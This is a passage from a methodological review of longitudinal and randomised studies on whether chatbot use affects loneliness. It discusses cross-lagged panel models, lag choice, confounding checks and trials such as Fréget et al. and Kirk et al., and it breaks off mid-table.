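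Once it has settled, nobody can tell it apart from a fixed 4 points. Usami explains that the two models are equivalent if the effects stay constant over time and researchers make suitable assumptions about the first measurement. This part of the dispute therefore matters less for a month of prompts sent to people who have been shy for decades than for three surveys spread across adolescence.

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that it is premature to recommend random intercepts for every study, and that adjusting for measured differences between people is often defensible. That seems fair for questions about years of use, but for questions about hours or days, chatbot researchers have good reason to separate out each person's usual level, because they will never know all the ways heavy and light users differ. Usami advises choosing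 a main model based on how the researcher thinks the data arose, then fitting the alternatives to see whether the answer changes.

None of these models removes the influence of a bad week. Suppose stress accounts for 30% of the within-person variation in both use and loneliness, and one day's stress correlates at 0.8 with the next day's. Even if use has no effect, the random-intercept model gives

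γ = (0.24 − 0.24 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = 0.18,

where 0.24 is 0.3 × 0.8. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, found false effects of this kind in simulations where a shared, slowly changing state affected both variables.

### Many ratings per person

With dozens of ratings from each person, researchers can let the effects differ between people as well as the usual levels. Hamaker, Asparouhov and colleagues (2018), in *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data*, did this with dynamic structural equation models. For loneliness, a simple version is

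yᵢₜ = μᵢ + y*ᵢₜ

y*ᵢₜ = βᵢy*ᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + γᵢx*ᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + dᵢₜ

with a matching pair of equations for use. μᵢ is the person's own usual loneliness. The difference from the random-intercept model is the small i on β and γ. A bad mood may linger for Ben and pass quickly for Ana, and chatbot use may be followed by more loneliness in one of them and less in the other.

Researchers could instead fit a separate model to each person and then look for similarities. The dynamic model assumes that everyone's equation has the same form and that their coefficients come from a common distribution, so the estimates for people with few answers also use other people's data. It gives the average effect and how much the effect varies between people.

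Hamaker and colleagues applied the approach to daily ratings from 101 younger and 103 older adults, who each took part on about 100 days. Stable differences between people accounted for 62% to 89% of the variation in positive and negative feelings, so the 60% in the earlier example was not too high. People's usual level of positive feelings was unrelated to their usual level of negative feelings. But on days when someone's positive feelings were higher than usual, their negative feelings tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.19).

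The analysis assumed that the data were normally distributed, that they had no trends or cycles, and that any missing answers were missing at random. The researchers describe these as strong assumptions, and a chatbot study would probably violate all of them to some degree.

### Short series, weekends and nights

A short series makes feelings look less persistent than they are. If Ruth has one terrible day out of ten, that day raises her ten-day average, so the next day looks less lonely relative to her average than it should. When researchers subtract each person's observed average, the bias in the carry-over is roughly −(1 + β) ÷ (T − 1), where T is the number of ratings per person. A true carry-over of 0.4 would come out at about 0.24 with ten ratings and 0.39 with a hundred. The cross-lagged effect can be wrong too, because the regression estimates it together with the carry-over. Dynamic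 structural equation models reduce the problem by estimating each person's usual level within the model, but ten ratings are still too few to be informative about one person's γᵢ.

Weekly cycles can make chatbot use appear to affect loneliness when it doesn't. If a participant uses the chatbot most on Fridays, to finish the week's work, and feels loneliest on Saturdays, their use will predict their loneliness the next day. Researchers can control for this by adding the day of the week and the time of day to the model.

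Trends are harder to handle. Ruth's use and her loneliness might both rise from October to December because the evenings are getting darker, and in a model without a trend this could look like an effect of one on the other. But the rise might also be the slow harm that the study is meant to detect, and removing each person's trend would remove the harm with it. Usami compares this to throwing the baby out with the bathwater. It seems best to report the results with and without personal trends, and to say that a two-month study can't distinguish slow harm from a seasonal change.

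Ruth's ratings at 10:00, 15:00 and 21:00 are also unevenly spaced, with gaps of five, six and 13 hours. A model that treats these gaps as equal will estimate a carry-over that is too weak for the afternoon and too strong for the night. Researchers can divide the day into short, equal slots and treat those without a rating as missing, or use a model that accounts for the actual hours between ratings.

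Neither solves the problem of sleep. *What happens at night stays in the dark* (Neubauer, Scott and colleagues, 2021) points out that dynamic structural equation models assume carry-over fades steadily as the time between ratings increases. Eight hours of sleep may not affect mood in the same way as eight hours of work. The simplest remedies are to estimate separate carry-over and cross-lagged effects for the first rating of each day, or to leave out the overnight step and check that the daytime results hold.

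### Choosing the lag

The lag is the time between the measured cause and the measured outcome. There is no single correct cross-lagged effect of chatbot use on loneliness, because the effect depends on the lag. Continuous-time models make this explicit by describing what happens at every moment instead of from one prompt to the next. Let x and y be a person's departures from their usual use and loneliness:

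dx/dt = −ax

dy/dt = −ay + bx

The left-hand sides are the rates at which use and loneliness are changing. Both fade back towards normal at rate a, and use pushes loneliness up at rate b. Solving the two equations gives the cross-lagged effect after D hours:

effect(D) = b × D × e^(−aD)

The formula includes D because a longer gap gives chatbot use more time to have an effect, and it includes the exponential term because a longer gap also gives everything more time to fade. Suppose b is 0.1 and a is 0.5 per hour.

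| Hours between measurements | Cross-lagged effect |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 0.030 |
| 13 | 0.002 |
| 24 | 0.00001 |

The effect peaks after 1/a hours, which is two hours here. It is larger at two hours than at one because use can affect later loneliness by two routes. Use can raise loneliness in the first hour, and 61% of that increase remains after the second. Also, 61% of the extra use continues into the second hour and raises loneliness then. Each route contributes 0.061 × 0.61, for a total of 0.074.

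A daily diary would miss this effect because after 24 hours it is about one five-thousandth of its peak, too small to detect with any realistic number of participants. A team that prompts people every two hours and a team that prompts them once a day could therefore publish contradictory findings about the same people, even if both analysed their data correctly. A diary might still show that people use chatbots more on lonelier days, but not whether the loneliness or the use came first.

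More frequent prompts don't always help. If both fading rates were 0.01 an hour, the effect would peak after 100 hours, or about four days, and an analysis from one prompt to the next would catch only the beginning of it. Researchers should choose a lag that suits the effect they are studying. They need a rating within an hour or two to study relief or irritation after a conversation, but a lag of weeks to study whether people see less of their friends. If they don't know how fast the effect is, they can send prompts at random times and estimate a and b from the many different gaps between them. The result still depends on assuming that the two rates stay the same throughout the day.

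### When both changes fall in the same interval

Marttila and colleagues' study shows that long gaps between surveys can leave it unclear which problem came first. They surveyed 753 Finnish adults about loneliness and problematic internet use every six months for three years, and analysed the answers with dynamic panel models. Neither variable predicted the other six or 12 months later. Within the same survey round, though, people who reported more problematic use than usual also tended to report more loneliness than usual (0.138 standard deviations in one direction and 0.118 in the other).

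They interpret this as each affecting the other at about the same time. But they estimated the two directions in separate models, so the coefficients may largely be one association counted twice. They also admit that one change could have come before the other within the six months. Someone might start using the internet heavily in month four, feel lonelier in month five, and still be high on both in month six. The survey would record these changes as simultaneous.

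A more sophisticated model can't recover the order of events if the data don't show it. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, describe six models for three rounds of data. One has only lagged effects. Another has no lagged effects, and the two variables affect each other within the same round. Two more have lagged effects plus a same-round effect of one variable on the other, with one model for each direction. All six have the same number of parameters and fit any dataset equally well, so fit can't be used to choose between them. The same is true after adding random intercepts. Muthén and Asparouhov conclude that the answer to their title's question is no. In their examples, they could often find support for the direction of an effect, but its timing was harder to establish.

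### What exact times add

A chat log helps with this problem because it shows when each session took place between two ratings. Number the ratings k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let uₖ be the minutes of use after rating k − 1 and before rating k. Then researchers can fit

yₖ = μ + β(yₖ₋₁ − μ) + γuₖ + dₖ

where y is the rating, μ is the person's usual level and d is the remainder. In an ordinary panel study, uₖ and yₖ would be two answers from the same questionnaire and could have come in either order. Here the order is certain, as with Ruth's evening session, which ran from 18:30 to 19:20, between her 15:00 and 21:00 ratings.

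Exact times also let researchers give recent use more weight. If an effect on loneliness decays exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per hour, about 43% of the effect present at the end of Ruth's evening session would remain at 21:00, an hour and 40 minutes later. Only about 2% would remain from the session that ended at 12:55. Adding up the day's minutes would give both sessions equal weight per minute. The decay rate should come from a pilot study or be estimated by the model itself, because trying a dozen rates and reporting the best one would bring back the problem of too many possible analyses.

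The association between a session and the next rating is still ambiguous. Ruth could have become lonely at any time between 15:00 and 18:30, opened the chatbot because of it, and still been lonely at 21:00. The record would look exactly the same if the session had made her lonely. Adjusting for the 15:00 rating helps only with loneliness that was already there at 15:00. If departures from her usual level fade at a rate of 0.5 an hour, just 17% of one would remain at 18:30, so the earlier rating is a weak predictor of how she felt when she started typing.

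Researchers can narrow this gap by separately analysing sessions that began within about half an hour after a rating. Prompts at random times will produce some of these by chance. The estimate will be less precise because there are fewer such sessions, but there is much less time for something unseen to happen between the rating and the session. If the apparent effect of use shrinks as this gap gets shorter, loneliness that arose before the session probably explains part of it.

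### When a cross-lagged effect is causal

Even with the order settled, γ is the causal effect of use only under several further assumptions:

- The researchers have measured and adjusted for everything that changes over time and affects both use and loneliness, such as Ruth's quarrel.
- Use and loneliness don't affect each other within a single step of the model, unless the model includes that effect in the right direction.
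- Stable traits have the same influence throughout the study.
- The lag, the trends and the shape of the relationship are right. An effect that appears only after two hours of use won't show up properly as a straight line.
- The earlier loneliness rating is accurate enough to adjust for.
- Missed prompts are missing at random, given what the researchers know.

The assumption that ratings are accurate is easy to overlook. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* attributes several published findings to a combination of a general association between two variables, imperfect measurement, and the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average. Usami describes a model that separates measurement error from real departures. It needs at least four measurements and may need about ten to give stable results, but an experience-sampling study collects that many.

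Nobody can confirm the whole list from the data. Researchers can, however, look for signs that an assumption has failed.

**Reversing time.** Researchers can run the same analysis backwards, predicting yesterday's loneliness from today's use while adjusting for today's loneliness. Today's use can't have affected yesterday's loneliness. In the example of the stressful week, the backward and forward estimates are both 0.18, which gives reason to doubt that the forward estimate reflects an effect of use. If use raised loneliness the next day and there were no carry-over in use, the backward estimate would be zero. Carry-over can make the backward estimate differ from zero even when the effect is real, so it makes more sense to compare the sizes of the two estimates than to require the backward one to be zero.

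The check can't distinguish a confounder from reverse causation, because loneliness yesterday may cause more use today. Rohrer and Murayama mention a related method by the sociologists Felix Elwert and Fabian Pfeffer, who use future values of the supposed cause to detect and reduce bias from missing variables.

One check is to test whether chatbot use predicts something it can't have affected. At 21:00, the app could ask how stressful Ruth's work was before 17:00, which a chatbot session at 18:30 can't have changed. If evening sessions still "predict" a stressful afternoon, she is turning to the chatbot on bad days, and the estimate for loneliness probably contains the same bias. However, a session that lowers her mood could also make her remember the afternoon as worse. Asking about a more objective fact, such as whether her train was late, avoids this problem, but that fact may have less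 to do with why she opens the chatbot. Passing the check is only mildly reassuring, because a quarrel with her sister could make her lonelier and lead her to use the chatbot without affecting her workload or her train.

Researchers can also compare chatbot sessions on different topics. If sessions about spreadsheets are followed by as much extra loneliness as sessions about break-ups, the content of the conversations is unlikely to be the cause.

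**An unmeasured confounder.** Suppose a study finds that loneliness is 4 points higher on evenings with a session, after all adjustments, but nobody asked about quarrels. In a linear model where a quarrel adds the same amount on every evening, the bias is

(points that a quarrel adds to loneliness) × (share of session evenings with a quarrel − share of other evenings with one).

Suppose a quarrel adds 20 points. If quarrels happened on 30% of session evenings and 10% of other evenings, they would explain the whole 4-point increase, since 20 × 0.2 = 4. If they happened on 40% of session evenings and 10% of the others, they would account for 6 points, so the 4-point increase would conceal a 2-point benefit. These percentages should be for evenings that are alike on everything the study measured.

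Researchers have to judge whether such numbers are plausible, but the study's own data can help. If they asked about bad news and cancelled plans, they can calculate how much each adds to loneliness and how much more common each is on session evenings. A missing confounder is not a serious threat if it would need to be five times as important as anything they measured to explain the result. But small effects on momentary loneliness are often under serious threat, because a confounder only as important as a cancelled dinner could explain them.

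## What longitudinal studies of chatbot users have found

Several research teams have surveyed the same chatbot users more than once, usually months apart. They disagree about whether using chatbots makes people lonelier, partly because they counted different things as use and waited different lengths of time between surveys.

### Using chatbots and feeling lonelier later

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested whether social use of chatbots predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts social use. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 people completed all four surveys. Each survey asked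 participants how often they had used chatbots over the past four months for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship. Only 26% to 30% had done so at any one survey, so the results depend heavily on a few hundred users.

People who reported more emotional isolation on a single question tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On the broader measure of social connection, only the link from low connection to later chatbot use was significant.

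In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests as an explanation that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape in a few months. That is plausible, but a significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another don't show that the two effects differ. The second effect might be almost as large but harder to detect. Folk and Dunn would need to test the difference between the two effects directly.

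The abstract and both press accounts give the direction of each result but no coefficients, and they don't name the statistical model. The model matters because stable differences between people could have produced the two-way link with isolation in a traditional cross-lagged panel model. The same finding from a model that separated out each person's usual level would be much better evidence of a vicious circle.

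To check for one kind of confounder, Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house, starting a relationship or breaking up. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a break-up tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but didn't use chatbots more. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between use and isolation. Smaller troubles, such as a bad month at work or a friend who had stopped calling, still could, because the survey didn't cover them.

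In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Jiangnan Hu found nearly the opposite among Chinese vocational students. Hu surveyed students at four colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart, and analysed the 1,200 with complete data. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third (a standardised coefficient of −0.166). A student who felt one standard deviation more supported would be about 0.9 points less lonely on a scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, the association was much weaker and not significant (−0.043).

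Hu's result doesn't contradict Folk and Dunn's as directly as it seems to, because Hu's model used students' ratings of 20 statements, such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for", and left out their minutes of use, which averaged 38.5 a day. By analogy, people who take more painkillers are probably in more pain, while people who get more relief from them are in less.

The choice of model is a more serious problem. Hu tried a random-intercept model, but it did not reach a stable solution, so the main results come from the traditional cross-lagged model. That model did not fit the data well until Hu added paths from each variable at the first survey to the same variable at the third. These paths may absorb some of the stable differences between students, but not necessarily all. Some students may feel supported by most things in their lives, including chatbots, and seldom feel lonely.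 In the earlier made-up example, stable levels that correlated at 0.5 produced a false effect of 0.13. If they correlated at −0.5, the false effect would be −0.13, not far from Hu's −0.166.

Because the random-intercept model failed, we don't know whether there were stable differences between students to remove. Hu therefore describes the results as predictive associations instead of causal effects within a person. We can reasonably conclude that students who felt supported by chatbots late in the semester were less lonely at the end of it than other students with similar earlier scores, but not that a student becomes less lonely after feeling more supported than usual.

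The size of the result also depends on the control variables. The coefficient was −0.091 with minimal adjustment and −0.165 after Hu added all the controls, which included depressive symptoms and support from real people. The figures for depression look odd. Average scores were almost identical at the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread), yet the share of students above the usual threshold jumped from 55.0% to 72.9%. Hu also recruited whole classes but didn't record which class each student was in, so the p-values are probably too small.

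Hu's model also includes an indirect path from chatbot support to more loneliness. Students who felt more supported by chatbots had more social anxiety at the next survey (0.161 and 0.158), and more anxious students were lonelier at the survey after that. This indirect association (0.038) was much smaller than the direct association with less loneliness. Support from chatbots predicted less loneliness among students with plenty of support from friends and family (−0.287), but barely did so among those with little (−0.023). If that difference held up, chatbots would be least helpful to the students who most needed company. But all these estimates come from the same model and have the same weakness.

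### Whether chatbots replace time with people

In their follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain how chatbots might lower well-being. They measured how much chatting had become part of a person's daily life (which they call intensity), whether the person used chatbots for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. They measured well-being with the same six questions as in their first study. The two surveys were 362 days apart on average.

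Intense users mostly remained intense users a year later (0.43). These are the main links between intensity and well-being:

| Link | Standardised coefficient | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity at the start → later well-being, adjusting for later intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | One year |
| Intensity at follow-up → time with people in person | −0.17 | Same survey |
| Time with people in person → well-being | About 0.14 | Same survey |
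| Intensity at follow-up → well-being, adjusting for time with people | −0.06 (not significant) | Same survey |

Time with people accounts for less than a third of the total link between engagement and well-being, although the abstract describes the links as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The indirect link through time with people is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, and the remaining direct link is −0.06. The direct link is no longer statistically significant once the model includes time with people, but that doesn't mean it is zero. The results for companionship and confiding are similar.

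The order of events is also unknown, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the follow-up survey. The models adjust for well-being and chatbot engagement at the start, which helps account for long-standing differences between participants. But the researchers would need a third survey, or an earlier measure of in-person contact, to tell whether that contact fell after people began using chatbots more.

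The researchers examined whether the timing of use mattered. They replaced follow-up engagement with simulated values, each a blend of what the person had reported in the two surveys. Engagement always predicted lower well-being, but the association weakened as the blend gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters more than use a year earlier. It could also mean that much of the association comes from whatever was affecting people when they filled in the second survey. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations.

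Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because about 60% had left Prolific, the site that recruited them. Of the roughly 478 who were still on the site, 439 came back. Compared with the original group as a whole, those who returned had used chatbots less intensely at the start, had lower well-being and were more often single. The study is therefore least informative about intense users, the people most likely to be harmed if displacement is real.

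The correction for dropout is better than the one in the first Character.AI survey, which had no variable that affected donation without also affecting well-being. This time the researchers included the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which was the strongest predictor of returning and has no obvious direct effect on well-being. This variable is still imperfect, because someone who has done thousands of online tasks may be out of work or stuck at home. The correction also can't account for people who dropped out because their lives changed after this study's first survey.

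### Links that appear in one survey but not over time

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, including conversation and translation. It used a parallel process latent change model, which estimates how much people change on several measures and whether those changes are related. In the cross-sectional results, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, which was in turn linked to lower well-being. This indirect link did not appear in the longitudinal results.

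The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. A selection effect would explain the results just as well, because lonely people might ask ChatGPT for advice more often without becoming lonelier as a result. Using ChatGPT for programming was linked to falling well-being over the six months, though not through loneliness. This result could be due to chance, since the study tested seven uses, or programmers might have had a stressful six months. The size of these links is unclear because the abstract gives no coefficients.

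Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults a year after a five-week study of social and emotional AI use. Problematic use correlated with loneliness measured in the same survey (0.29), but hardly at all with loneliness measured 14 months earlier (0.03). Because the sample was small, the true correlation with earlier loneliness could be as high as about 0.2.

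The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people's reasons for using AI predict problematic use a year later. Each person rated four motives: escaping problems, relieving loneliness, entertainment and getting things done. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. Each motive separately predicted problematic use, but the researchers could not tell which mattered most.

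Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so calling motivation an "early signal" of it goes a little too far. Some participants may already have had a problem when they first described their motives. Motives also changed little over the year (a correlation of 0.75), so the earlier ratings may predict problematic use mainly because they resemble the later ones. There was also little problematic use to predict, as only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale and nobody's average reached "somewhat agree". The 35 people who didn't return were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition (74% compared with 47%).

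Suh and colleagues also found that using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of the link between motivation and problematic use than frequency of use did (0.32 against 0.10). This supports coding the content of chat logs instead of just counting minutes. But they measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the problematic use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Some of the association therefore comes from counting the same behavior in both measures.

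Marttila and colleagues' six-wave Finnish study found the same pattern over a longer timescale, with links within survey rounds but none between them. It is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because the surveys ran from spring 2021 to autumn 2023 and were about the internet in general. The analysis covers the 753 people who answered all six surveys, about half of the 1,530 who began.

Links like these may come from effects that fade before the next survey, or from a bad month that raises both problems. A person's mood while answering might also produce them, since someone having a miserable afternoon may judge both her friendships and her internet habits more harshly than usual.

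### Why the results differ

| Study | Interval | What people reported about use | What predicted what later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 4 months | How often they used chatbots socially | Isolation and use predicted each other; low connection predicted use |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Intensity, companionship, confiding | Early engagement predicted later engagement, but not well-being directly |
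| Hu | 8 weeks | Feeling supported by chatbots | Support predicted less loneliness in one interval of two |
| Japanese cohort | 6 months | Seven uses of ChatGPT | No link through loneliness; programming predicted lower well-being |
| Suh and colleagues | 12 months | Motives for using AI | Stronger motives predicted problematic use |
| Marttila and colleagues | 6 months | Problematic internet use | Neither predicted the other |

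The best-supported finding is that lonelier people later use chatbots more for company. Folk and Dunn found this with both of their measures, but only in one exploratory study. The evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness is weaker because it depends on a single question in the same study.

The intervals range from eight weeks to a year, so these studies could have missed an effect that lasts an evening. Their results are also compatible with chatbots helping users at first and harming them later. In Dunn's earlier experiments, people felt more connected right after talking to a chatbot, but she argues that this doesn't mean chatbots are good for them in the long run. Testing that argument would require measuring the immediate and long-term effects in the same people.

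All six studies rely on what people said about their own use or experience. People's estimates of their phone use match logs poorly, and Folk and Dunn asked people to remember four months of chatbot conversations. Surveying people repeatedly doesn't fix this. If people who feel isolated overestimate their chatbot use, their reported use would predict isolation four months later even if chatbot use had no effect on it, because isolation tends to last and a single question measures it imperfectly.

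### Whether anyone has paired logs with prompts

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no published study that pairs donated logs of everyday chatbot use with several self-report prompts a day. The searches did not cover registries of planned studies, so such a study may already be under way.

Zhao and colleagues' study of people who gave up AI assistants came closest to combining chat logs with repeated momentary self-reports. Participants answered a short questionnaire about mood, socialising and work on eleven separate days, and a browser extension checked whether they had used ChatGPT. But they answered it only once a day, and the researchers measured loneliness only in longer surveys several days apart. The researchers compared two randomly assigned groups and did not test whether a particular conversation came before a change in how someone felt.

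Other studies have used only half of the method. Sehgal and colleagues used donated chat logs but had only one depression score per person. Deng and colleagues and Quan and colleagues each collected repeated mood ratings, but only around chatbot sessions.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies use experience sampling or continuous logging, because two surveys can't show how use and well-being change together. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, calls for studies that follow young chatbot users and measure their use in detail, for example with experience sampling. It recommends surveying participants often enough to detect changes in each person's risk, and recording whether they seek treatment, since a chatbot might delay treatment.

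Researchers have already paired repeated self-reports with social media data. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* began with a pilot in which four 16- and 17-year-olds answered prompts for three days, downloaded their social media data and looked at it in a visualisation tool. The teenagers commented on the length and clarity of the questionnaires, and the researchers used the pilot to find technical problems before recruiting through six schools for a feasibility study. A chatbot study could follow much the same procedure, using a ChatGPT export instead of the social media download.

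## Testing causes with randomisation and outside events

Whether someone uses a chatbot on a given evening may depend on a quarrel that no researcher recorded. If researchers decide at random who uses a chatbot, or on which evenings, quarrels and bad weeks should be about equally common in the groups or evenings they compare. Several teams have now run randomised trials with chatbots, but they randomised different things, and people usually cite the best-known trial for a result that didn't come from its randomisation.

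### Minutes that nobody assigned

Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes at the end, whichever version they were assigned.

Participants chose for themselves how many extra minutes to chat. The research questions that Phang and colleagues list as pre-registered, meaning fixed publicly before the trial began, compare the chatbot versions and the kinds of conversation, not time spent. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week could have become lonelier and also chatted for longer, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for the breakup. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest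 user averaged under 28, so we can't learn much from the trial about someone who spends three hours a night with a companion chatbot.

The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants were less lonely on average after the four weeks, but they might have become less lonely without one, for example because some had joined during an unusually bad month.

The results for the assigned conditions changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported some advantages for voice over text, but these were smaller among people who used the chatbot for longer. In the October 2025 revision, they found no significant effects of the conditions. Some stored copies labelled as the second version still contain the March paper, so it helps to check the text before citing the trial.

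Part of the explanation may be that the March findings relied on how each condition's apparent effect varied with minutes of use. If voice itself changes how long people chat, voice and text users who chatted equally long are no longer comparable groups. The number of comparisons may matter too. Two contrasts between versions and two between kinds of conversation, each tested on four outcomes, make 16 tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The October result is the one to use for the effect of the conditions. The link with heavier use is an observational finding, even though the data come from a trial.

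### Asking 12,365 people to talk to a chatbot

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) came much closer to randomising use. They asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The request substantially increased social and emotional use of AI. It also made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

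*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study with 12,365 participants. Those asked to chat with AI spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone less inclined to go out.

The researchers had not simply predicted harm. In Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), they set out opposite possibilities in advance. Talking to AI might help people make sense of their worries or keep them dwelling on them, and it might support friendships or replace them. They also specified the main regression:

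Yᵢ₂ = α + βTᵢ + γYᵢ₁ + θXᵢ + eᵢ

Yᵢ₁ and Yᵢ₂ are person i's loneliness before and after the 28 days, Tᵢ is 1 for people asked to chat and 0 for the others, and Xᵢ is a set of characteristics such as age and household size. β is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being asked to chat, whether or not the person complied. Leaving out people who ignored the request would undo the randomisation, because they may differ from those who complied.

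The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and with this many people even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The planned sample, 8,000 people expected to finish, gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. With between 8,000 and 12,365 people in the analysis, a difference of around 0.04 would be significant at the usual threshold, before any correction for multiple tests. The result is good evidence that the request made people lonelier on average, but it doesn't show that the increase was large.

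It is harder to tell which part of the request had this effect. The researchers had no chat logs, so at the end of the month they asked participants how many days they had talked to AI about personal matters. People who had agreed to do it daily had an obvious reason to overstate the number. The control group had no daily task, and thinking about one's problems every evening for a month might make some people feel worse even if they wrote in a notebook instead of talking to AI. Participants also knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

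Still, Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial is consistent with that result. Giving up AI assistants for two weeks lowered loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations. One trial added AI use and the other removed it, so participants' dislike of being given a task would not easily explain both results.

### Trials that found no change in loneliness

According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for two weeks. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and Sam did no better than the journal. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but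 students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li thinks the chats with Sam may have lacked the chance to support someone else, though the trial didn't randomise that separately.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They uploaded time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session, and those who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group reported wanting company and support more on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

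This null result is weak evidence against a small effect, because only 155 people finished the trial, 78 of them in the chatbot group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of about 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. Another study of Replika found that using it can alleviate loneliness, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

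Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), and mostly for the better. The researchers suggest that the chatbot affects people's social lives because they see a mind in it. But they didn't randomise how humanlike it seemed, and they found no link between how humanlike people thought it was and their scores on the social health questionnaire. Someone who likes Replika may give generous answers to both questions.

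### Warmer and colder chatbots

Researchers can also test causes by giving everyone a chatbot and randomising how it behaves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included joking, simulating emotion and showing interest in a continuing relationship. They separately randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics.

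At the first session, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment to the warmer models grew, however. Each week, people using them felt sadder when their conversations ended than people using colder models did, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less.

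Based on whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell, 23% of participants were in that category. That percentage isn't alarming on its own, because 25% would be there if coin tosses decided both directions. The randomised comparison is more informative: about one extra person fell into the category for every 23 who used warmer models. This is relevant to emotional dependence, although feeling sad at the end of a conversation is much milder than being unable to cope without it.

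Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 standard deviations, interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06). To see whether this was harm or a missed benefit, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The personal group looked much the same as this third group and the politics group looked a little better, but the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies. The figure for politics also seems to contain a misprint, because an estimate of 0.09 shouldn't be almost at the bottom of an interval from 0.08 to 0.25.

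*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomised what information a chatbot had about its users. For five days, 992 participants asked it for relationship advice. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had answers from an intake survey, and a third's had neither. Afterwards, people in the summary and no-information groups were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This would matter for whether chatbots displace human advice, but every group used one, so the study can't show whether comfort would have fallen anyway. The difference between groups is more trustworthy because people were assigned at random. Those whose chatbot had survey answers were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot had no information about them.

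| Trial | What researchers randomised | Length | Loneliness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | 28 days | Higher with AI |
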